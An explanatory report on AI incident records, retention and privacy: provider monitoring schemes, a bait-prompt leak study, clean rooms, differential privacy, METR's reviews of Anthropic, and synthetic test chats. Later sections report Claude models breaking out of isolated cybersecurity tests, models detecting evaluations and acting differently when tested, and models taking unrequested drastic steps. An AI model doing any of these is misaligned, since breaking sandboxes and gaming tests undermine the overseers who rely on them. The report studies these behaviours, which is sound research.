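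Anthropic staff could open a stored conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic automatically deleted the text after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it. A later version of the policy widened the exception for safety investigations to cover any data that Anthropic's automated systems have flagged, so Anthropic can also keep text beyond 30 days when the flag was a mistake.

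These arguments show that a provider needs to keep some data, but not that it needs to keep it for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic spoke only of storing data "for a meaningful period of time". If an attacker waits 20 days between steps, a 30-day window will never contain more than two of them. Anthropic would need figures on how attackers space their requests to show why 30 days is better than ten or 90, and a controller needs much the same evidence under the GDPR's storage limitation rule.

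### What stopped customers from accepting it

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report, it wrote that retention posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. By 1 September it was ready to offer an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the objections Anthropic had heard.

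Several of them concern *contracts*. A company that lets a new vendor store sensitive data has to tell its own customers and update its agreements with them. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, said it promises confidentiality to every customer. *Internal policy* adds requirements for how a company stores and audits sensitive data. *Secrecy rules* in some sectors restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Many customers in regulated industries could accept a person checking a flagged conversation, as long as the reviewer is one of their own trained staff.

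Banks had the same concern. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose membership includes security chiefs from the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on the design. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had to decide "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". The IARDC, which disciplines lawyers in Illinois, calls ZDR the ideal setting for lawyers' AI tools. It warns that tools without ZDR may be unsuitable for sensitive personal information, especially if the client has not given informed consent.

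None of the customers Anthropic quotes mentions the GDPR, perhaps because many are large American firms. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* argues that the GDPR and the rules on health and financial records would make it awkward for European buyers to approve storage by the provider. Some of the contract terms may also stem from the GDPR, since Article 28 requires a processor to get the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor. But that duty applies even without retention, because an AI company that only generates replies is already processing the data. The 30-day rule would have caused trouble mainly where a firm had promised its customers that the AI company would store nothing.

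The evidence therefore suggests that contracts, professional secrecy and internal rules are the main obstacles, and that the GDPR is a secondary one. But this evidence comes from companies that helped design the replacement, and Help Net Security points out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI described its alternative on 19 August, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that serious misuse may show only across several interactions, but proposed to detect it without taking the text away from the customer. Private Safety Processing works as follows:

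1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing software screens it individually.
2. The prompt and reply go into encrypted storage that the customer controls.
3. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions in that storage.
4. If it finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short automated notice that names the category and severity of the suspected misuse without the underlying text.
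5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own systems and may share text with OpenAI to appeal, to explain legitimate activity or to help with an investigation.

OpenAI also announced a version in which it stores the text and the customer controls the encryption keys, of which OpenAI's staff would have no copy. In both versions, the monitoring software has to read the text, so the customer's key must be available to that software in some form. Encryption protects the text from a curious employee or a thief who copies the disk. Whether the software passes on only the category and severity depends on how OpenAI has built it.

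OpenAI's current terms also let it replace a customer's ZDR for a particular model with one of two fallback categories, after advance written notice. Under **Private Retention**, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. The logs may hold flagged content and a sample of other requests. Under **Safety Retention**, OpenAI may keep conversations that its software flags as possible violations and have people read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

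The two companies' positions were closer than they looked in August. Anthropic required retention for nearly everyone who used its strongest models, while OpenAI kept the right to impose it on customers it chose. A pharmacy with a ZDR contract at OpenAI could not assume ZDR would cover every future model.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own customer-held monitoring, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), thirteen days after OpenAI's preview. It was probably more than a quick reply to OpenAI, because Anthropic had consulted over 100 customers and the bank group had worked on it for months. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR, so Anthropic temporarily gave up, for those customers, the retention it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may have judged them unlikely to misuse the models,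 but their passwords were as vulnerable to theft as any other customer's.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Prompts and replies move to the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. Automated software then analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, stolen credentials and agents that do more than their users intended.

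When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from storage or feed into its usual alert system. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company reviews them. For customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the same kind of monitoring, and the data stay within its environment.

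| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | With the customer | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | Up to 30 days of requests together | Related interactions | A rolling window of unstated length |
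| What the provider's staff see | Flagged conversations, through restricted tools | Category and severity of the alert | No conversation text |
| Who investigates | The provider | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

The two newer designs differ most in who receives an alert. OpenAI learns that something serious may have happened and can suspend the account. Under EFS, the alert goes to the customer, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no equivalent signal to its own staff. This works well if a thief has stolen a bank's password, since the bank wants to stop the thief. But if the customer is itself the source of the misuse, the first warning would go to the suspect. Anthropic reduces that risk by deciding which organisations are eligible, and its software still screens individual requests.

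Separate storage could also hide part of a pattern. If an attacker uses passwords stolen from two companies, each company's storage holds only part of the evidence. Neither provider explains in its announcement whether its software can combine the evidence.

EFS moves storage to customers, who, as The Stack notes, must still keep data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Suppose the Belgian pharmacy had ZDR and kept no chat logs of its own. To use EFS, it would have to start storing conversations containing health data, set and justify a retention period, find an exception under Article 9 and search the stored conversations when its own customers asked for their data. It would also need to settle whether Anthropic is a controller for the automated monitoring, since Anthropic decides what the software searches for.

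### What the developer can still learn

Under EFS, detection continues, but Anthropic cannot read the conversation to find out why a safeguard failed. According to Pogorelec, it also does not train models or classifiers on EFS data. To diagnose or correct the failure with real text, Anthropic depends on what the customer chooses to share.

The loss affects analysis more than training. Anthropic had already promised not to train on business customers' data without permission, and it said the June rule was not an attempt to do so. Under that rule, an approved reviewer could open a flagged conversation and see, for example, that an attacker had split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. With a Safety Case, that work falls to the customer's security team, which may know little about how language models fail and has no access to the model's internals. The customer also has little reason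 to keep investigating once it has changed the stolen password.

Voluntary sharing can also mislead a developer. Suppose the software raises 200 alerts, of which 40 are real misuse and 160 are false alarms. Customers share half of the false alarms, because they want the software to stop bothering them, but only a tenth of the real cases, which are embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits. The developer sees 80 false alarms and four real cases, and concludes that about 5% of alerts are correct, when the true figure is 20%. A developer who relied on the shared cases might make the software less sensitive because it underestimated how accurate the alerts were.

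Attacks that the software misses produce no alert to share. OpenAI's Private Retention partly remedies this by keeping a sample of other requests. A newer detector could search that sample for cases the older one missed and report how many it found, without showing anyone the text. The provider would learn how often the older detector failed, but not how the attackers got past it.

Probably none of these systems would have flagged the warfarin chat, because it involved no misuse, but EFS could still help incidentally. If the pharmacy kept the stored conversations long enough, its staff could find the chat when the family complained, analyse it and decide whether to send it to Anthropic, although sending it would mean handing over evidence against the pharmacy itself.

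### How customers can check the promise

Customers who hold their own logs can verify part of the arrangement by checking their audit records to see when the monitoring software read the stored text. Those records don't cover the earlier stage, when the prompt was on the provider's servers and the model was answering it. Someone could copy the text there without accessing the customer's storage.

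In August, The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI would have to publish a technical white paper before outsiders could check its central claim, that its system connects interactions without anyone at the company reading them. OpenAI's documentation now refers to one. A white paper lets specialists look for weaknesses in the design, but only an audit or an outside test can show that the running system follows that design. Help Net Security raised a similar doubt about EFS. Because Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the monitoring window, customers cannot work out what an attacker might hide by acting slowly. Attackers could also use that figure, which is a reason to keep it secret, but Anthropic could give it to a regulator or auditor in confidence.

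### The Dragos experiment

In November, the industrial security company Dragos published *Three breaches, endless leaks*, an outside test of what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. Dragos's chief research officer, Moore (2026), reported three breaches at AI providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored ZDR settings. The test did not cover EFS or Private Safety Processing.

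From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. As bait, each prompt contained web links and working login keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts that appeared in no other prompt. If someone later used a link or key, the team could tell which prompt had leaked and by which route. According to *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026), the team traced about 2,000 routes. Many of the routes ran through *routers*, services that accept a request and forward it to one of many companies running the model. McDaniel's employer sells tools that keep such secrets out of prompts.

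The failures differed by kind of provider. The first group were *hosting companies*, which run models for others. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three of them, one as early as mid-July, and that none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys in them within hours. At the other two companies, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR setting, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). ZDR can limit how many old prompts a thief finds, but it cannot protect a prompt that the thief intercepts on arrival.

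*Resellers* caused leaks without any break-in. On one marketplace, each request goes to the cheapest seller, who could switch on logging and keep the customer's prompts. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals using home internet connections.

In the third case, the systems of one Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". On 24 November, MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, stored them in security logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax said it had switched off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the links, and found no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties. If that account is right, the company's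 security monitoring kept data from requests that were supposed to have zero retention.

Dragos also recorded large US providers returning after a request to open links from the prompt. An opened link proves that some system extracted it, but not that anyone stored the rest of the prompt.

OpenRouter, a large router, responded by removing three providers, which it did not name. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for a particular model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of these withdrawals were only precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting the bait method to repeat the checks, and wants validation before it restores any endpoint.

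Bait can show that a provider broke its promise but not that it kept it, because a provider that stored every prompt would still pass the test if it never opened a link or tried a key. The results are also better evidence about long chains of routers, resellers and hosts than about a direct contract with a large developer, which Dragos considers the least exposed option short of running a model oneself.

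Long chains also make the incident record less complete. McDaniel reports that one router forwarded requests to a marketplace it had not disclosed, and that one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. If the pharmacy had bought its model through that seller, its log would contain the daughter's forty messages and the system prompt, but not the hidden tokens. Replaying the log exactly might therefore not reproduce the failure.

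## Can outside analysts study the records without taking copies?

Suppose a university lab wants to know how often the Belgian pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice about missed doses. If the pharmacy sent redacted copies of the chats, the lab might still be able to identify some customers, and the copies might lack the details that make an answer dangerous. Instead, the pharmacy could keep the chats and run the lab's analysis on its own server. In a clean room, analysts run approved queries on sensitive records and take out only results that have been checked.

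### From a question to a result

Bejan, in *How To Study Data That You Do Not Have Access To*, sets out the basic procedure, with the US Census as the example. At the pharmacy, it might work like this:

1. The pharmacy loads the chats onto a secure server and creates an account for a named analyst.
2. The analyst gets mock data, which have the same format as the real chats but invented contents, and uses them to write and test the code.
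3. The analyst submits the code. The pharmacy's staff check that it answers the agreed question and doesn't, for example, print whole chats.
4. The approved code runs on the real chats, on the pharmacy's server.
5. Staff or software check the output for anything that could point to one customer, such as a very small count. The analyst then downloads the answer.

The server should also log each query, who approved it and what was exported, so that an auditor can reconstruct what the analyst learned.

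The mock data are a weak point because they contain only what the pharmacy thought to imitate. If the analyst's code searches only chats labelled "medicines", it will miss the warfarin case, which the pharmacy's software probably labelled "delivery".

The GDPR also still applies to work done in a clean room. Running the query is processing, so the pharmacy needs a legal basis and an exception for the health data. The lab may share responsibility even if it never sees a chat. In Wirtschaftsakademie (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company with a Facebook page was a joint controller of the visitor data behind its statistics. The company received only anonymous figures, but it had helped choose what Facebook measured. If approval takes two months and a timer deletes chats after 30 days, the chats that prompted the question will be gone before the lab can study them.

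### The LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots

The best-known trials involved social media. In 2022, the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, companies and civil society groups against extremist content online, started a programme to let outsiders study algorithms without exposing user data or trade secrets. It used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that runs outsiders' code where the data are stored. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), a 2023 pilot at Dailymotion was the first in which outside researchers studied a social media platform through an integrated tool of this kind.

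*OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, reports that four outside researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn and received results. LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data on what its recommendation system had shown to users, according to OpenDP, the project that supplied the privacy software. The organisation OpenMined says in *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* that the researchers were able to audit the recommendation systems at both companies. It has since listed Reddit among its deployments.

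The pilots show that an outsider can audit a working commercial system without holding a copy of its data. They are weaker evidence that this would work for chatbots, because a person or program has to read a chat to decide whether the answer was dangerous, whereas an auditor can count records of LinkedIn showing someone a post. The pilots were also limited to two companies that had volunteered.

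### Hardware that proves which code is running

The analyst may wonder whether the pharmacy ran the approved code, and customers may wonder who else could look at the server. Some processors can help with both problems. They keep a program and its data in a secure enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the server's administrators cannot normally read. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. In this exchange, known as remote attestation, the analyst compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code. The pharmacy's system can make the same comparison before it releases the key that decrypts the chats.

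In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such guarantees are stronger and easier to audit than a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and how to handle appeals and incidents. Any update to the program changes its fingerprint, so someone has to inspect and approve the new version.

Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program received complete data. The pharmacy could delete the warfarin chat before loading the rest, and the program's fingerprint would be the same. To rule this out, the pharmacy would have to create an earlier record of what its logs contained, for example by depositing a fingerprint of each day's chats with a third party. Even then, the record would reveal only tampering that happened after the deposit.

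### What differential privacy guarantees

A clean room that checks each result separately can still reveal facts about one person, because an analyst can combine results. Suppose it releases no count below 50. The analyst learns that 51 customers asked about warfarin, and then that 50 of them live outside a certain village. Subtracting shows that one customer in the village asked about warfarin, and the neighbours may be able to guess who.

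Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and for any set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

In words, including the daughter's chats can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as leaving them out. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy protection. For a count to which each person adds at most one, the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The noise is then within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time.

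| ε | Any result becomes at most this many times likelier | A 50% suspicion that someone is in the data can rise to | Noise in a count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | Within 30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | Within 3 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | Within 0.6 |

"Differentially private" therefore means little unless the company also publishes ε. The ε values also add up over repeated queries. If the lab divides a total ε of 1 equally among 20 questions, each gets 0.05, and the noise in each count can reach about 60 in either direction.

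The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's records. If the system protects each chat separately, a customer with 40 chats gets much weaker protection than the stated ε. Protecting each account as a whole fixes this, and it also protects the mother as long as she appears only in her daughter's account. If her son also writes to the pharmacy about her from his own account, her protection is weaker.

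### Summaries of millions of chats

All these queries require the analyst to know what to look for. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for finding out what people use Claude for without employees reading the conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users, another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and analysts see only the resulting groups.

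Clio found a network of accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions and on a sensible minimum group size, with no mathematical limit on what a description could reveal. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when a company aggregates the data. In 2025, researchers at Google published Urania, a similar system that uses differential privacy. It adds noise when it forms the groups and when it picks their most common keywords. A language model then writes each description from the keywords alone, so it cannot repeat a sentence from somebody's chat. The drawback is that the noise may remove a rare word such as "warfarin".

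Both designs are poor at finding rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million chats will appear about five times in five million. If the system drops groups smaller than 50, analysts will never see it, even if the software puts all five chats in the same group. The system would need about 62 million chats to have a 95% chance of including at least 50 cases. A company that handles 100,000 chats a day would need about 620 days to collect that many, and if it deletes chats after 30 days, it never holds more than 3 million. It could keep the summaries for longer, but it would have to show that they were anonymous or justify the longer storage.

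The grouping can also hide a failure. Clio-style systems normally sort conversations by subject, so the warfarin chat would probably end up among thousands of harmless questions about medicines. The group's description would not show that one answer was wrong.

Once someone has identified the failure, the company can ask a narrower question, such as how many replies allowed a double dose of a blood thinner. Differential privacy is less of an obstacle to this kind of count. With an ε of 1, a true count of five would usually come out between two and eight. But an automated grader has to decide which replies qualify, and even with a 0.01% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 500 good replies along with the five failures. An outsider who receives only the total cannot separate them. Someone with permission to read the flagged chats must first confirm the real failures and enter them for the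 clean room to count.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

In a voluntary clean room, the company decides who gets in and which questions they may ask. A pharmacy that fears a lawsuit has a reason to refuse a query about dangerous dosing advice. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives much of the control over those decisions to a regulator. It covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines.

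Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding, explain why they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules in force since October 2025 let the regulator specify a secure environment for the analysis.

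The vetted-researcher process in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a useful model for AI because someone other than the company under study approves the research. The process also needs enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, which a separate provision of Article 40 covers.

A chatbot falls under these rules only if it belongs to a designated service, so the pharmacy's chatbot would not. The law also doesn't settle how much a researcher needs to see. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford experts call for greater access to platform data* recommends giving vetted researchers detailed information about how users and algorithms interact, because current data sharing makes it hard to identify what causes harm and who is responsible. For a chatbot, much of that interaction is the conversation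 itself. The law gives regulators more latitude to demand the text through their own powers of investigation.

### Counting failures from outside

Researchers with no access to the records can still use news reports, lawsuits and whatever companies choose to publish. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate from such sources how often chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage harm in conversations where people in the US sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

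They searched two public databases built largely from news reports, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They then made a separate estimate from published figures on chatbot use.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
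| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual people. The others are safety tests and general reports, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

The estimates of millions start from figures OpenAI published in October 2025. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December, so that percentage would be about 1.3 million people a week worldwide. Mengesha and colleagues applied the same percentage to US users of all the main chatbots. They assumed, based on OpenAI's tests of its models, that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, falling to about 8% by the end of the year.

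The database entries and the estimate measure different things. News reports mostly cover cases in which someone was physically harmed, while the estimate includes any inadequate reply, so dividing the number of entries by the estimate would not give the share of failures that reach the public. Still, nobody could have guessed the scale of the problem from a dozen entries, and the estimate rests almost entirely on figures from OpenAI's own logs.

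The estimate may also be too high, because OpenAI ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, in which a model probably fails more often than in ordinary ones. The estimated share of bad responses fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 because OpenAI's newer models did better in OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while harm per conversation falls, but they give that classification a probability of only 58.6%.

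In a clean room, analysts could measure the rate of bad replies instead of relying on their weakest assumption. If the rate were about 8%, they could estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, from a random sample of some 2,800 relevant conversations. Approved graders would have to read those conversations inside the room, but only the resulting percentage would leave it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

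An evaluator can also go into a company and read the evidence directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done this at Anthropic, where the evidence included internal reports and records of the company's own tests.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that claim for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters because monitoring becomes more important as models grow more capable.

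Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that they did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

Preparing material for an outsider can also uncover failures that a company missed in its own search. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, staff found another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further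 cases of similar severity. The search covered tests, training and other internal logs, so it does not set a precedent for searching customers' chats.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. It said Anthropic was not simply publishing the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Neither reason concerns users' privacy, so better redaction of personal data would not have made this material public.

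METR used its wider access to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public could check little of the reasoning behind the wider assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

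An evaluator with this much access must also keep secrets. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy makes companies more willing to give evaluators access, but it also makes the work hard for other experts to repeat. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly makes up for this by letting METR disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them. The November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

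## Can a synthetic version stand in for a real failure?

The pharmacy cannot keep the warfarin chat forever, but it will want to test every future version of its chatbot for the same mistake. It could test with a synthetic reconstruction, an artificial record written to reproduce the failure without the real person's details. Engineers can rewrite the original chat with false details, write new chats from a short description of what went wrong, or have software generate a dataset that resembles the company's traffic. Versions further from the original usually protect the family better, but they are less likely to reproduce the failure.

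### Rewriting one chat

The simplest approach keeps all forty messages and consistently replaces the names, dates and incidental facts. For example, the daughter becomes a son and the parcel goes to Ghent, but the warfarin, the weak kidneys and the missed dose stay.

A rewritten chat can stand in for the real one only if the exact wording doesn't matter, and sometimes it does. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, each in five paraphrases. On average, all five answers were safe for 53.24% of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21.39%, and the answers were mixed for the other 25.37%. Part of that variation may be chance, since a model can answer the same words differently twice. The requests were also borderline by design, so a dosing question may be less sensitive to wording. Still, engineers should check that the old model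 also fails on the rewritten chat.

### Writing new chats from a description

The engineers have to decide what mattered in the original chat before they can write new ones. Suppose they suspect that four features of the warfarin chat mattered: a relative asks on the patient's behalf, the patient takes a blood thinner and has weak kidneys, the conversation moves from a delivery to medicine, and the last question is leading ("should she take two today?").

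They give this list to a language model, which writes 20 chats about invented families, each 12 messages long. The engineers run each chat 25 times on the model version that failed, with the same system prompt and software. They also run the original 500 times. When the results differ, they change one feature at a time. These figures are invented.

| Version | Dangerous answers in 500 runs | Rate |
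|---|---|---|
| Original chat, 40 messages | 60 | 12% |
| Synthetic, 12 messages | 4 | 0.8% |
| Synthetic, 40 messages | 52 | 10.4% |
| Synthetic, 40 messages, last question names the drug again | 3 | 0.6% |
| Synthetic, 40 messages, patient has healthy kidneys | 49 | 9.8% |

The short chats almost never fail, so the description must have left something out. It didn't give the conversation's length. The failure returns when the engineers extend the chats to 40 messages, and nearly disappears when the last question names the drug again. This points to the software around the model, which cuts the oldest messages, including the one that mentions warfarin. The kidney disease makes the advice more dangerous but does little to cause it, so the pharmacy can leave the disease out of the permanent test, which also protects the mother's privacy.

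The long synthetic chats fail 1.6 percentage points less often than the original. With 500 runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is about −2.3 to 5.5 points, and it would be wider if some of the 20 wordings failed much more often than others. Similar failure rates also don't prove a shared cause. Applying the repair to both versions is a further check. Here the repair is a rule that the software never cuts the drug's name. If the original stops failing but the synthetic chats don't, the chats were failing for some other reason.

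### Why the comparison cannot wait

All of this depends on having the original chat. If the pharmacy had already deleted it, the 0.8% rate would have made the mistake look rare, and the engineers would have had no reason to add 28 messages. The pharmacy can keep a record of the 12% rate after deleting the chat, but it can no longer test new suspicions on the chat.

If the pharmacy deletes chats after 30 days and the family complains on day 20, the engineers have ten days to find the cause, write the variants and run them. They also need the AI company to keep the old model version available. If ten days is too short, the pharmacy should pause deletion for this one chat and record why. Synthetic chats can preserve only the failures that someone notices before the pharmacy deletes the original, because after that the engineers have no record to work from.

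### Simulated customers are too helpful

A fixed script of customer messages stops making sense once a new model replies differently from the old one. Testers often have a second language model play the customer instead, but simulated customers can be easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users gave all the relevant information at the start, cooperated when the agent made errors and never showed real frustration.

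This would ruin the test in the warfarin case, because a simulated daughter would probably name the drug again when asking about the missed tablet, and the chatbot would then answer correctly.

Simulated users also change the kinds of failure that occur. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) attributed 48.9% of failures with simulated users to the agent, compared with 24.5% with human users. Reading a few simulated chats may not reveal such differences, because each chat may look realistic by itself while the whole set does not. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares simulated conversations as a group with about 1,000 real ones from 16 areas of use.

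### Do models behave differently when a test looks artificial?

Models can often tell artificial scenarios from real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one model builds a test scenario for another from a short instruction, which is close to writing chats from a description. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, they showed the tested model a Petri transcript and a real one and asked which looked more like real use. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the Petri transcript half the time.

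They then tried to make the scenarios more realistic. At each step, Petri drafted four versions of its next move, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and the test continued with the most convincing one.

| Tested model | Artificial transcript chosen as more realistic, ordinary Petri | After the refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
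| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The refinement made scenarios follow their instructions less closely. The effect was strongest with GPT-5.5, whose criticism reflected the purpose of the test only about 9% of the time. Engineers who refined a synthetic warfarin chat this way might get a very realistic conversation that no longer contained the failure.

The models also misbehaved differently in the more realistic scenarios. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, while Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the scenarios having become longer and less blunt. The experiment does not show how much of the change came from models recognising the test.

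Williams and colleagues provide more direct evidence that GPT-5.2 responds differently to real chats and conventional alignment tests. It reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real ChatGPT conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of the tests. When the researchers replayed users' own words, the rate was within 2.6 times that of real use. Their monitors also flagged such reasoning as affecting the model's decisions more often in the tests than in the replayed chats. This is a good reason to rewrite a chat only lightly when privacy allows it.

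Telling a model that it is talking to real customers is not enough to make a test pass as real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given such a system prompt still put the probability that they were being tested at 15–55%. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

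The pharmacy could use a simple check from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic. For Beam, the rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. A large gap would suggest that the pharmacy's synthetic chats look contrived, but a small gap would not rule out that the model recognizes them without saying so.

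### Generating a dataset under differential privacy

A company can also generate thousands of artificial chats at once and use differential privacy to limit how much any one person's record affects them. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to do this without showing it the real chats. The model writes a chat, and software scores its similarity to the private collection, adds noise and returns only the noisy score. The model learns to write chats that score well.

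They tested the method on WildChat, treating its public conversations as private. To measure usefulness, they trained the small model GPT-2 on 2,000 chats from each source and counted how often it correctly predicted the next token in real chats.

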